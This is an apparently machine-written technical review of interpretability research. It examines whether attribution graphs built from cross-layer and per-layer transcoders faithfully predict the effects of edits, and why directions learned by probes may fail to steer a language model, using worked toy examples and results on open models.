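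Both measures get worse over later layers, but at different rates. Direction deteriorates gradually, while Ameisen and colleagues call the effect on magnitude potentially "catastrophically detrimental". A wrong magnitude can make the error large even when the direction is good. If the cosine stays at 0.8 but the predicted change is three times as long as the actual change, the formula gives an error of 1 + 9 − 4.8 = 5.2.

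Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause. The original model divides the residual stream by its current size before each layer receives it, which limits how much a large perturbation can affect that layer. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the size from the unperturbed run. If an activation is (10, 0), the next layer receives (1, 0) in both models. After an edit adds (0, 10), the original divides by the new length and the layer receives (0.71, 0.71), a change of (−0.29, 0.71). The surrogate divides by the old length and the layer receives (1, 1), a change of (0, 1). The two changes have a cosine of 0.92, but the surrogate's is 1.3 times as long. If every layer made the surrogate's change another 1.3 times too long, it would be about 14 times too long after ten layers. This example illustrates the suspected mechanism, which they did not test separately.

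CLTs had little advantage over PLTs here, and the two had comparable cosine similarities. PLTs had lower error one layer after the perturbation, but errors built up slightly faster over several layers in the largest PLT replacement models. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT may benefit from features that write directly to later layers, which shortens paths through the replacement model.

The CLT's advantage is clearer for matching tokens and building readable graphs. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs. Lindsey and colleagues' joint project also found that CLTs had better replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. On GPT-2, this held even when the two had the same number of parameters.

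The results for dictionary size are similarly mixed. Larger CLTs match more tokens than smaller ones, but they are slightly worse at predicting the direction of perturbation effects and fall further behind at predicting their size. Choosing a dictionary by its match rate could therefore yield one that is worse at predicting edits.

### The case studies as tests

Most published support for attribution graphs comes from case studies, in which a researcher infers a mechanism from the graph and then edits the features involved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats a graph as a hypothesis until someone has made such edits. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues sort related features into groups called supernodes and usually multiply every activation in a group by −1.

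The 18-layer model completes the acronym prompt with "DAG". In the graph, each word's features lead to features for its initial, which lead to features for the whole answer. Suppressing each word's features weakened the features for its initial, as expected. But suppressing the group for an A in second place, or the group for "DA", had only a minor effect on the answer, although both are on the path to it. Suppressing the A group did affect the answer at a steering strength of −5 instead of −1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this group contains one feature, while the group for D contains six. That is a reasonable explanation, but a prediction is hard to refute if researchers can raise the steering strength until they see an effect.

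The same model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph contains two parallel paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. If the paths are also parallel in the model itself, suppressing one should lower the answer's probability and leave the other path mostly unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues found this when they suppressed either path. This is a good test because it includes a prediction that something will *not* change, though constrained patching may have contributed to this result by blocking knock-on effects inside the patched range.

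The surrogate's most precise predictions are for the addition prompt "36+59=". Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number suppressed the whole pathway of features for the sum's last digit and left the features for the sum's rough size mostly intact. Suppressing the features for "about 30" or "about 59" did the reverse. The prediction held in both directions, which strongly supports the existence of two separate pathways.

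The exact answers are weaker evidence. Of the two described earlier, 98 fits the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself, but 91 does not. If each edit replaced the 5 in 95 with another digit at random, at least one of the two answers would fit by chance about one time in five. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

Grouping features makes all of these tests easier to pass. Suppose the surrogate predicts an effect of 1 for each feature, and the true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single feature then has an effect in the predicted direction 84% of the time. For six such features with independent errors, the total effect has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so it is in the predicted direction more than 99% of the time. A successful test of a group is evidence about the group, but predictions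 for its individual features may be less reliable.

Ameisen and colleagues report results for the end layer with the largest effect, which biases the size of the drop in the answer upwards. This biases the pattern of effects on other features less, because they did not choose the layer to make that pattern look right. In the addition experiment, the separation between last digit and rough size is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any single effect.

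### Why the case studies succeed despite poor long-range prediction

Ameisen and colleagues note that the decay over many layers seems to conflict with their successful case studies. Most of the apparent conflict arises because the tests require different things of the surrogate.

In the perturbation test, the surrogate has to compute every layer after the perturbation, and its errors build up. In a case study, constrained patching fixes the MLP outputs up to the end of the chosen range, so the MLPs have to respond as predicted only in the layers after that. If the range ends near the top of the model, even an edit to a feature in layer 1 depends on only a few layers of prediction, and Ameisen and colleagues found reasonably good agreement over that distance.

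The case studies also require much less detailed predictions. Suppose that an edit changes the final activation by (2, 3, −1) in the original model, and that the surrogate predicts (6, −3, 3). The cosine between these vectors is zero, and the predicted change is about twice as long as the true one. But if the preference between two tokens depends only on the first coordinate, both changes favour the same token, and a researcher who looks only at which token gains will record a success. In practice, this agreement may not be luck, because researchers choose the strongest paths in the graph, and in FLUX the graphs predicted the strongest effects best.

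Errors in the predicted size of an effect hardly matter in case studies, because the researcher sets the steering strength by trial and error. To change an answer, Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse a feature when ablating it should have been enough, or add a feature at well above its usual activation. They suspect this is because their edits capture only part of each mechanism.

Both results can therefore be true. A graph from a good CLT can often show which group of features pushes an answer in which direction, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much one feature will change another feature ten layers later.

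### Replications on open models

In a joint project, Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-2, and have reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally make sense, though some parts are uninterpretable and others are missing. Because the models are small, their behaviours are often simpler than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This work includes Hanna and colleagues' edit from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

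Mazur and colleagues improved on the usual case study by having annotators compare images without knowing which edit produced them. One of their graphs contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses cat features. They inferred that reversing this feature alone would not turn a dog into a cat, because other features still represent the dog, and the edit produced a cat in 0 of 36 images. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Combining the two edits at lower strengths produced a cat in 36% of images.

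In these experiments, unlike in their ablation test, the edited feature's transcoder replaces the MLP, so the transcoder's reconstruction error could cause some of the change. One control suggests that this effect is small. When they edited two features ranked as unimportant in the graph for reflections, with the same method and strength as for the important ones, all 85 images stayed the same.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether choosing features with the graph works better than simpler methods. FLUX tends to draw some objects red even when the prompt asks for another color, as with a white stop sign. They suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, and compared different methods of choosing those three, using 240 images per method.

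| Choice of the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. By this measure, the graph's main benefit was fewer destroyed objects. Co-activation, which requires no model of the computation, was nearly as good at finding features that change the colour.

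A finding from one model may also not hold in another. The companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a different word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

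Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the edit on seven combinations of open model, CLT and rhyme, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In every combination the edit worked at only one position, as in Claude. But that position was the last token of the prompt or the one before it, right next to the rhyming word, where an edit can push a word into the output even if the model doesn't plan ahead. The edit made the new word probable enough to change the generated text in only two combinations, where the word's probability was 0.48 and 0.85.

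The results depended heavily on the choice of CLT. For Qwen3-0.6B and the same rhyme, the best probability was 0.009 with one CLT and 0.0000015 with another. The original model was the same in both cases, so a failed edit with one CLT is weak evidence that the model lacks the mechanism.

Jacopin then let the models write whole lines and edited the line break. In 703 of 720 samples, the added word became the first word of the new line and the rhyme at the end did not change. The CLTs might have lacked the right features, or Jacopin's search for features that directly promote rhyming words might have missed them. So Jacopin ran a last test without a CLT, copying the entire residual stream at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied. These small models apparently keep little or no information about the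 coming rhyme at the line break, so no surrogate could have found a plan to edit there. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how far the Claude finding generalises, but notes that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale.

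## When the surrogate gets the same answer by a different route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can predict a layer's output correctly using a mechanism that the original model lacks. Transcoder training seems to leave little room for this, because a per-layer transcoder has to predict each layer's true output from its true input in a single nonlinear step. The paper compares this constraint to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step. Many algorithms return the same sorted list, but two that also meet this requirement are probably the same algorithm.

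### Low error with the wrong parts

Researchers usually can't check whether a transcoder's features are correct, because nobody knows the correct features of an ordinary language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small language model on children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Each MLP output is then a sum of at most eight known vectors. They then trained a transcoder on one layer, giving it 8,192 features with 8 active at a time, so it could in principle have copied the layer exactly.

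The transcoder's normalised error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the most similar feature was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. (Random vectors would give about 0.24.) An SAE trained on the same outputs did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a cosine of 0.465. Rare neurons may explain part of why the error can be so low when the features match the neurons imperfectly, because the average cosine counts every neuron equally, while a neuron that is almost never active adds almost nothing to the error.

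In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a similar gap in a larger model. They trained new MLPs to imitate one MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B. A new MLP with the same design and number of neurons left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but it contained close matches for only 72.6% of the original neurons. An MLP with an eighth as many neurons left only 15.2% unexplained. It could have copied at most 12.5% of the original neurons, but it closely matched only 0.9%.

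### A feature for a repeated data point

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate. Two neurons per coordinate do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. In the training data, each coordinate is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly these two features per coordinate.

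Olah then replaced some of the training inputs, 5% in one experiment, with copies of a single point:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The transcoder now learned a feature that detects p and writes p, with learned numbers λ and b:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original layer has no such feature and processes p like any other input. The transcoder's features for the first three coordinates also changed so that they were no longer active on p.

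The cause is the sparsity penalty, because the correct mechanism needs three active features on p and a datapoint feature needs only one. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that the product of the two controls whether datapoint features form.

The error on p can be zero, but edits near p go wrong. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is correct. If a researcher lowers the first coordinate from 1 to 0.5, and no other feature switches on, the first three outputs become

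Original: (0.5, 1, 1)

Transcoder: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

The transcoder predicts that the edit will change all three coordinates, but in the original it changes only one.

### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes as the original does. The Jacobian J of a layer is the matrix of its derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. At p, the rows for the first three coordinates are

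Original: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

Transcoder: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

Jacobian matching adds a penalty to the training loss for the difference:

‖J(MLP) − J(TC)‖²

Here the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Computing whole Jacobians during training would be extremely expensive. Olah therefore multiplies both by a random vector v and uses

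K × average over v of ‖J(MLP)v − J(TC)v‖²

where K is a constant that depends on the typical length of v. The product Jv is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v, and standard training software can compute it without building the matrix. In the example, let each entry of v be +1 or −1 at random, with K equal to 1. The three signs agree a quarter of the time, and the squared difference is then 12. Otherwise it is 4. The average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, the same as the exact penalty.

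The Jacobian is a good target because it captures the mechanism of a single layer better than the weights do. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights changes the weights but not the computation. The Jacobian stays the same, because it is the sum over active neurons of

(output weights) × (input weights)ᵀ

Its value on different inputs also shows which neurons are active together. Matching it amounts to training on tiny edits to the layer's input, the limiting case of the perturbation tests in the previous section. In the toy model, doing this removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the coordinates in p remained slightly mixed.

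A transcoder can lower this penalty without learning the right mechanism. Take a feature with activation ReLU(100x − 99.9). At x = 1 its activation is only 0.1, so a penalty on total activation hardly affects it, but its slope is 100. Features like this can correct the Jacobian while contributing almost nothing to the output. To discourage this, Olah suggests a sparsity penalty based on tanh, which is closer to counting active features than adding up their activations, and a penalty on each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

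Olah also argues against matching the Jacobian perfectly if the original model uses superposition. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons, which also help represent other features. When this feature is active, the Jacobian should have one large component for it and nine small ones for the other features. A transcoder that reproduced the small components would be modelling a side effect of how the model stores features. Nobody knows how closely to match the Jacobian, and Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

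### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

A CLT has more freedom than the transcoders in Olah's sorting comparison because it can produce a later layer's output without going through the steps in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., ICML 2026) demonstrates this with a network with hand-set weights.

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

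e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1 while f and h are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and the answer is true.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough sparsity pressure none of its second-layer features were ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them each activated on one of the inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both layers' values directly.

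Now set e to 0 after the first layer:

Original: i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0

CLT: i = 1

Editing e doesn't change the CLT's answer because the feature that writes i reads only a, b, c and d. An attribution graph from this CLT would show i coming directly from the inputs, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that editing e cannot affect the original network's answer. PLTs trained on the same network learned both steps.

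Ablating the CLT's own feature would not expose the mistake. Suppose the feature for this input writes 1 to each of e, g and i. Removing it in the CLT sets all three to 0. Subtracting its first-layer contribution in the original sets e and g to 0, which makes i = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so the edit transfers. Halving the feature would expose the mistake, because the CLT predicts i = 0.5 but the original gives ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.

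### How the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

The usual training loss makes it cheap for a feature to write to additional layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training CLTs, gives a sparsity penalty of this kind. For each feature it is

tanh(C × a × ‖d‖)

where a is the feature's activation, C is a constant, and d is one long vector made by joining the feature's decoder vectors for all layers. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the length of d is only √N. N separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of N. With C and a equal to 1, one feature that writes to two layers costs tanh(√2) = 0.89, while two features that write to one layer each cost 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. Some CLTs instead keep a fixed number of the most active features, and for them the extra decoder vectors cost nothing.

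The first-layer features have to be active anyway to reproduce the first layer's output. Adding a second decoder vector to them therefore increases the sparsity penalty less than activating a second-layer feature would, even if the second-layer feature matches the original computation. Nothing else in the loss favours the steps the original model takes. This causes depth collapse, where the CLT represents a computation over several layers as a single step from an early layer.

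However, the number of features a lookup table needs can grow quickly with the size of the problem. If the toy network had to check ten pairs instead of two, the original design would need 21 neurons, but a table would need 1,024 features just for the inputs with a true answer. The sparsity penalty doesn't limit this growth because it applies to active features, not to the size of the dictionary, but a real dictionary has a limited number of features. Lange and colleagues accept that shortcuts of this kind may be infeasible for many computations in real models.

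### Signs of depth collapse in language models

If depth collapse happens in real CLTs, their early layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs, also trained jointly across layers, had a similar number in every layer. The difference therefore comes from the CLT's ability to write across layers, not from the activations themselves.

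They also built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma-2-2B, using existing dictionaries. With the CLT, nearly all of the positive contribution to the most likely token came from features in the first two layers, whereas with PLTs it came about equally from all layers.

Neither result proves that the CLTs are wrong, because even a CLT that describes the model correctly should have its features somewhat concentrated in early layers. It can use one early feature where several layers of the model keep amplifying the same feature. To tell amplification from a true sequence of steps, Lange and colleagues recommend blocking the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote. The behaviour should survive if the layers merely reinforce the same feature, but if the later layer turns an intermediate result into something new, it should fail, as it does in the XOR network.

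Their most detailed case is a passage from the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with close to 100% probability. The PLT graph contains two groups of late features that together produce this answer. One promotes forms of "sell". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. When Lange and colleagues steered the present-tense features at −0.7 times their activation, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell".

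The present-tense features are not specific to this licence. They were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering them on an invented licence also moved the model's predictions towards words like "publishing" and "licensing".

Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph. It had a feature that promotes "sell" and one that is active on the commas in the list, but these connected mostly to features in the first two layers, many of which just identify tokens. According to the PLT graph, the model uses general grammar and adds a correction for the memorised text, whereas according to the CLT graph, it only looks up the memorised text.

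Lange and colleagues point out that the PLTs could be the misleading surrogate. Gemma may use a shallow lookup, and the steps in between may be artifacts of the PLTs. The steering results make this less likely, because the original model responds to the present-tense direction as expected from its label. But a direction that promotes certain verb forms could change the output even if the model doesn't normally use it on this prompt. The feature could also be missing because of a flaw in this particular CLT, given how much Jacopin's results varied between CLTs for the same model.

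### Whether the route matters if the predictions are right

One reader of this work objected that an unfaithful circuit only matters if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the XOR network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange called the idea interesting but replied that faithfulness is a stronger claim than correct prediction. Two networks could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, although their circuits would differ.

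The reader's test would probably show that the CLT computes the answer differently in this case. On the input (3, −1, 1, 1), the original network has e = 3 and g = 0, so i = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, even though c and d are equal. Nothing about fitting a lookup table to the 16 ordinary inputs would make it give the same result.

Much of the disagreement disappears for anyone who wants to edit the original model. An edit to an intermediate value gives the later layers a new input, even when the prompt is unchanged. In the XOR network, no ordinary input makes e equal 0 while a is 1 and b is −1, and the CLT's prediction for that state is wrong. Lange's two multiplying networks would also respond differently to a change in one of their partial results.

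### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In their October 2026 comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski judged transcoder features against the neurons of the original MLP. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match the input and output directions of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

All 13 open transcoders examined, from models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, contained neuron features. In one dictionary from two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9% of the features but 63.8% of the feature activations, because they are active much more often than other features.

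They then compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP using cosine similarity. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together.

This is a direct test of whether very small edits transfer. A feature with encoder e and decoder d contributes the matrix d eᵀ to the transcoder's Jacobian, and its overlap with the MLP's Jacobian J is

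dᵀ J e

This number measures how far the MLP's output moves along d when its input moves slightly along e. For most features that don't match a neuron, the original MLP produces little of the response that the transcoder predicts. Superposition can't easily explain the difference, because the small components that Olah describes would lower the similarity for every kind of feature.

No surrogate with so few active features could reach a similarity of 1. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the original MLP's most active neurons, in the same number as the transcoder's active features, the similarity in late layers was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than for the transcoder, most of the way to the best possible value.

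Their evidence from repeated training runs is more mixed. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for features that appeared in both. With transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active and have about 260,000 in total, about 20,000 features recurred, and about 60% of those were neuron features. With a type that gives each feature its own activation threshold, 67,000 recurred, but the whole dictionary had only 13,000 neuron features. Many of the recurring features must therefore not match neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain them. The Jacobian results come from this second type, so a feature can recur reliably and still contribute little to the match with the MLP's Jacobian.

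Another experiment tested ablations in the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, on addition. Other researchers had traced much of the model's ability to add to 28 neurons in one layer. One open transcoder for that layer had 87 features that write to the same part of activation space as those neurons. The table gives the model's accuracy at addition after each edit.

| Edit to the original model | Accuracy at addition |
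|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| Remove the 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| Remove all 87 features | 30.6% |
| Remove only the 63 features that closely match a neuron | 75.2% |
| Remove only the other 24 features | No noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 poorly matched features are artefacts of training, but the table doesn't fully support this. When the 63 well-matched features are already gone, removing these 24 as well lowers accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, so the 24 features' output matters in that case.

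They also looked at two open CLTs and found that features resembling a neuron write less to later layers than other features do. They suggest that the cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original model. However, this is weak evidence for depth collapse, because a neuron writes only to its own layer. A feature that copies one should therefore write little to later layers, whether or not the other features are correct. Apart from the addition experiment, they tested faithfulness only for very small changes, not for edits of ordinary strength.

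### Proposed fixes

Lange and colleagues think the most promising quick fix is to base the penalty on the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, instead of the length of the single vector made by joining them. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about N instead of √N. They had not trained a CLT this way. One reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The lengths of the decoder vectors also varied more, which made the penalty harder to tune. This is one informal report, but it suggests that the shape of the penalty may not be the main cause.

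Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. This would prevent long jumps, but not short ones like the shortcut in the XOR network, which spans only two adjacent layers. It would also cut the number of decoders in an 80-layer model from 3,240 to a few hundred. Lange and colleagues also suggest penalising large differences in the number of active features between layers, though this could make a CLT learn spurious features for a layer that does little. They had not systematically tested any of these ideas.

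They also propose rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski have tested related methods on per-layer transcoders. In one, they started each encoder vector at the input direction of a neuron instead of at random. After training, 92% of encoder vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron, compared with 11% for ordinary training. In another, they added a term to the loss that pulls each feature towards a combination of four neurons. This improved the match with the MLP's Jacobian but raised the unexplained variance by 0.018 and made the replacement model's predictions worse. These methods also rely on neurons being the right reference, which may be wrong where the model stores a concept across many of them.

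Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), change the surrogate's design instead. They argue that transcoders break computations into too many small pieces, such as a feature just for "6 + 9 ends in 5", when the model may be using a more general geometric method. A transcoder with 20 active features can also respond to at most 20 independent directions of change in its input, which limits how well its Jacobian can match the MLP's. Their replacement for an MLP layer computes

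f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

where φ decides whether transform t is active, and the matrices Uₜ and Vₜ apply a linear operation to the whole input. One transform can therefore respond to many directions at once.

In tests on the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*, the new design matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. Transcoders also matched it less well as they grew, while the new design was more stable. However, the new design makes edits harder to write into the original model. A transcoder feature always writes along the same decoder vector, but what a transform writes depends on the input, so there is no fixed direction to add or subtract.

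## Why a direction that reads a concept may not control it

A probe can read a property with perfect accuracy even if no later layer uses it. For example, the residual stream may still encode the topic of the first sentence when that information doesn't affect the model's next-word prediction. Editing along the probe's direction may then have no effect on the output.

Let F(h) be an output of the original model, such as the log-probability of a word, as a function of the activation h. Adding a small vector v changes it by about

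v · ∇F

where ∇F, the gradient, lists the rate at which F changes with each coordinate of h. Training a probe makes no use of ∇F. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a minimal example. Suppose a model stores the same number X in two coordinates, so that h = (X, X), but later layers read only the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads X perfectly. The gradient is (0, 1), so its dot product with the probe's direction is 0, and adding any amount of (1, 0) changes nothing.

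### Reading a concept and moving it

Even when the model uses a concept, the probe's weight vector may be the wrong direction to add. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) described this problem for classifiers trained on brain recordings. Researchers often assumed that the channels with large weights contained the signal, but this can be false. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

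Their simplest example has two channels. In terms of activations, let

h = (s + n, n)

where s is the concept and n is an unrelated signal. The probe w = (1, −1) is perfect, because w · h = s. But when s rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). The probe needs its second weight only to cancel n.

Steering with the probe gives

h + α(1, −1) = (s + n + α, n − α)

This is the activation the model would have had if s were higher by 2α and n were lower by α. If another part of the model uses n, the edit disturbs that part too. Adding (1, 0) instead changes only s.

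Ablation has a similar problem. Deleting the part of h along the probe's direction gives

h − (s/2)(1, −1) = (n + s/2, n + s/2)

The probe now reads 0, but the concept is still present, and half of it has moved into a coordinate that did not contain it before. Subtracting s(1, 0) instead removes the concept completely, leaving (n, n).

Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and the direction in which the concept moves activations a pattern. They derive the pattern a that belongs to any linear filter. For a single probe it is

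a = Σw / Var(w · h)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If s and n are uncorrelated and have variances S and N, then

Σw = (S + N − N, N − N) = (S, 0)

Dividing by Var(w · h) = S gives (1, 0), as expected. The filter and the pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but a language model's activations rarely meet this condition.

A filter can even give its largest weight to a coordinate that contains no information about the concept. In another of their examples, the averages of two classes differ only in the first coordinate, but the noise in the two coordinates is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second coordinate twice the weight of the first. The classifier's score correlates at 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone.

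For a yes/no label, a simple estimate of the pattern is the difference between the two classes' average activations. The covariance between the activations and the label always points along this difference, which is exactly the pattern of a probe fitted by least squares. But the difference of means includes everything that varies with the label in the data. If the French texts in a dataset are also more formal, the difference of means for French will include formality.

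An SAE learns separate vectors for each feature, an encoder vector for reading it and a decoder vector for writing it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites work by Haufe and colleagues as a reason to steer with the decoder vector.

Checking an edit with the probe that supplied it will not reveal any of these problems, because adding αw raises the probe's score by α‖w‖² whatever the model does with the result. *RAPTOR* (2026), which uses probes to find steering directions, counts steering towards a concept as a success when the probe's probability reaches 0.9999. Its success rate by this measure is nearly perfect, which shows that the edits moved the activations along the probe's direction, but not that they changed the model's text.

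### Early edits with probes

The best-known early success was with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a flipped disc. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even for boards that cannot occur in a legal game.

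Their probes were small neural networks, because linear probes for black and white discs had worked poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs". The model represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is, so the direction for black reverses with every move. With the "mine" and "theirs" labels, adding a probe's direction was enough to edit the model's representation of the board.

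These edits are good evidence that the model uses its representation of the board. A failed edit would have been harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the model doesn't use the information, or that it does but the probe's direction is a poor choice for editing it.

*Amnesic Probing* (2021), by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, removed information instead of changing it. They trained a linear probe on the language model BERT to read a property such as part of speech, deleted the direction the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could read the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt BERT's word predictions.

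The two-coordinate example shows why Elazar and colleagues had to repeat the deletion, and how repeating it can remove other information. After the first deletion, both coordinates equal n + s/2, so a second probe can still partly read s. Deleting that probe's direction, (1, 1), sets both coordinates to zero, which removes n along with s. They therefore compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

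*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the two kinds of direction using true and false statements. The difference-of-means direction classified new statements about as well as the one found by logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. But it was more effective at making the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false, as the distinction between filters and patterns would suggest.

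### Detection and steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, repeated this comparison on a much larger scale. They used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they collected texts with and without it, then used several methods to find a direction from those texts.

They first tested whether each direction could detect the concept in new texts. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Then they steered the model along the direction while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0. They chose the steering strength for each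 concept using half the instructions and computed the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Wu and colleagues built both directions from the same texts and added each to the activations in the same way, so the choice of direction explains the gap.

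The two SAE rows show the same thing for dictionary features. Picking the feature that best detects the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

ReFT-r1, a method introduced by Wu and colleagues, also learns a single direction, but part of its training adds the direction to the model's activations and rewards it for making texts with the concept more likely. Unlike an ordinary probe, it therefore learns from the effects of its own edits. It steered better than the difference of means, which suggests that even a good estimate of the pattern can be far from the best direction to add. Asking the model to include the concept worked better still.

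### Features that respond and features that act

*AxBench* chose SAE features by their labels, which people or language models usually write after looking at the texts that activate each feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this selects the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model produce it.

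For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder vector promotes most when it is passed directly to the model's output step. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary contains V tokens, they compute

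(1 − r/V) × p

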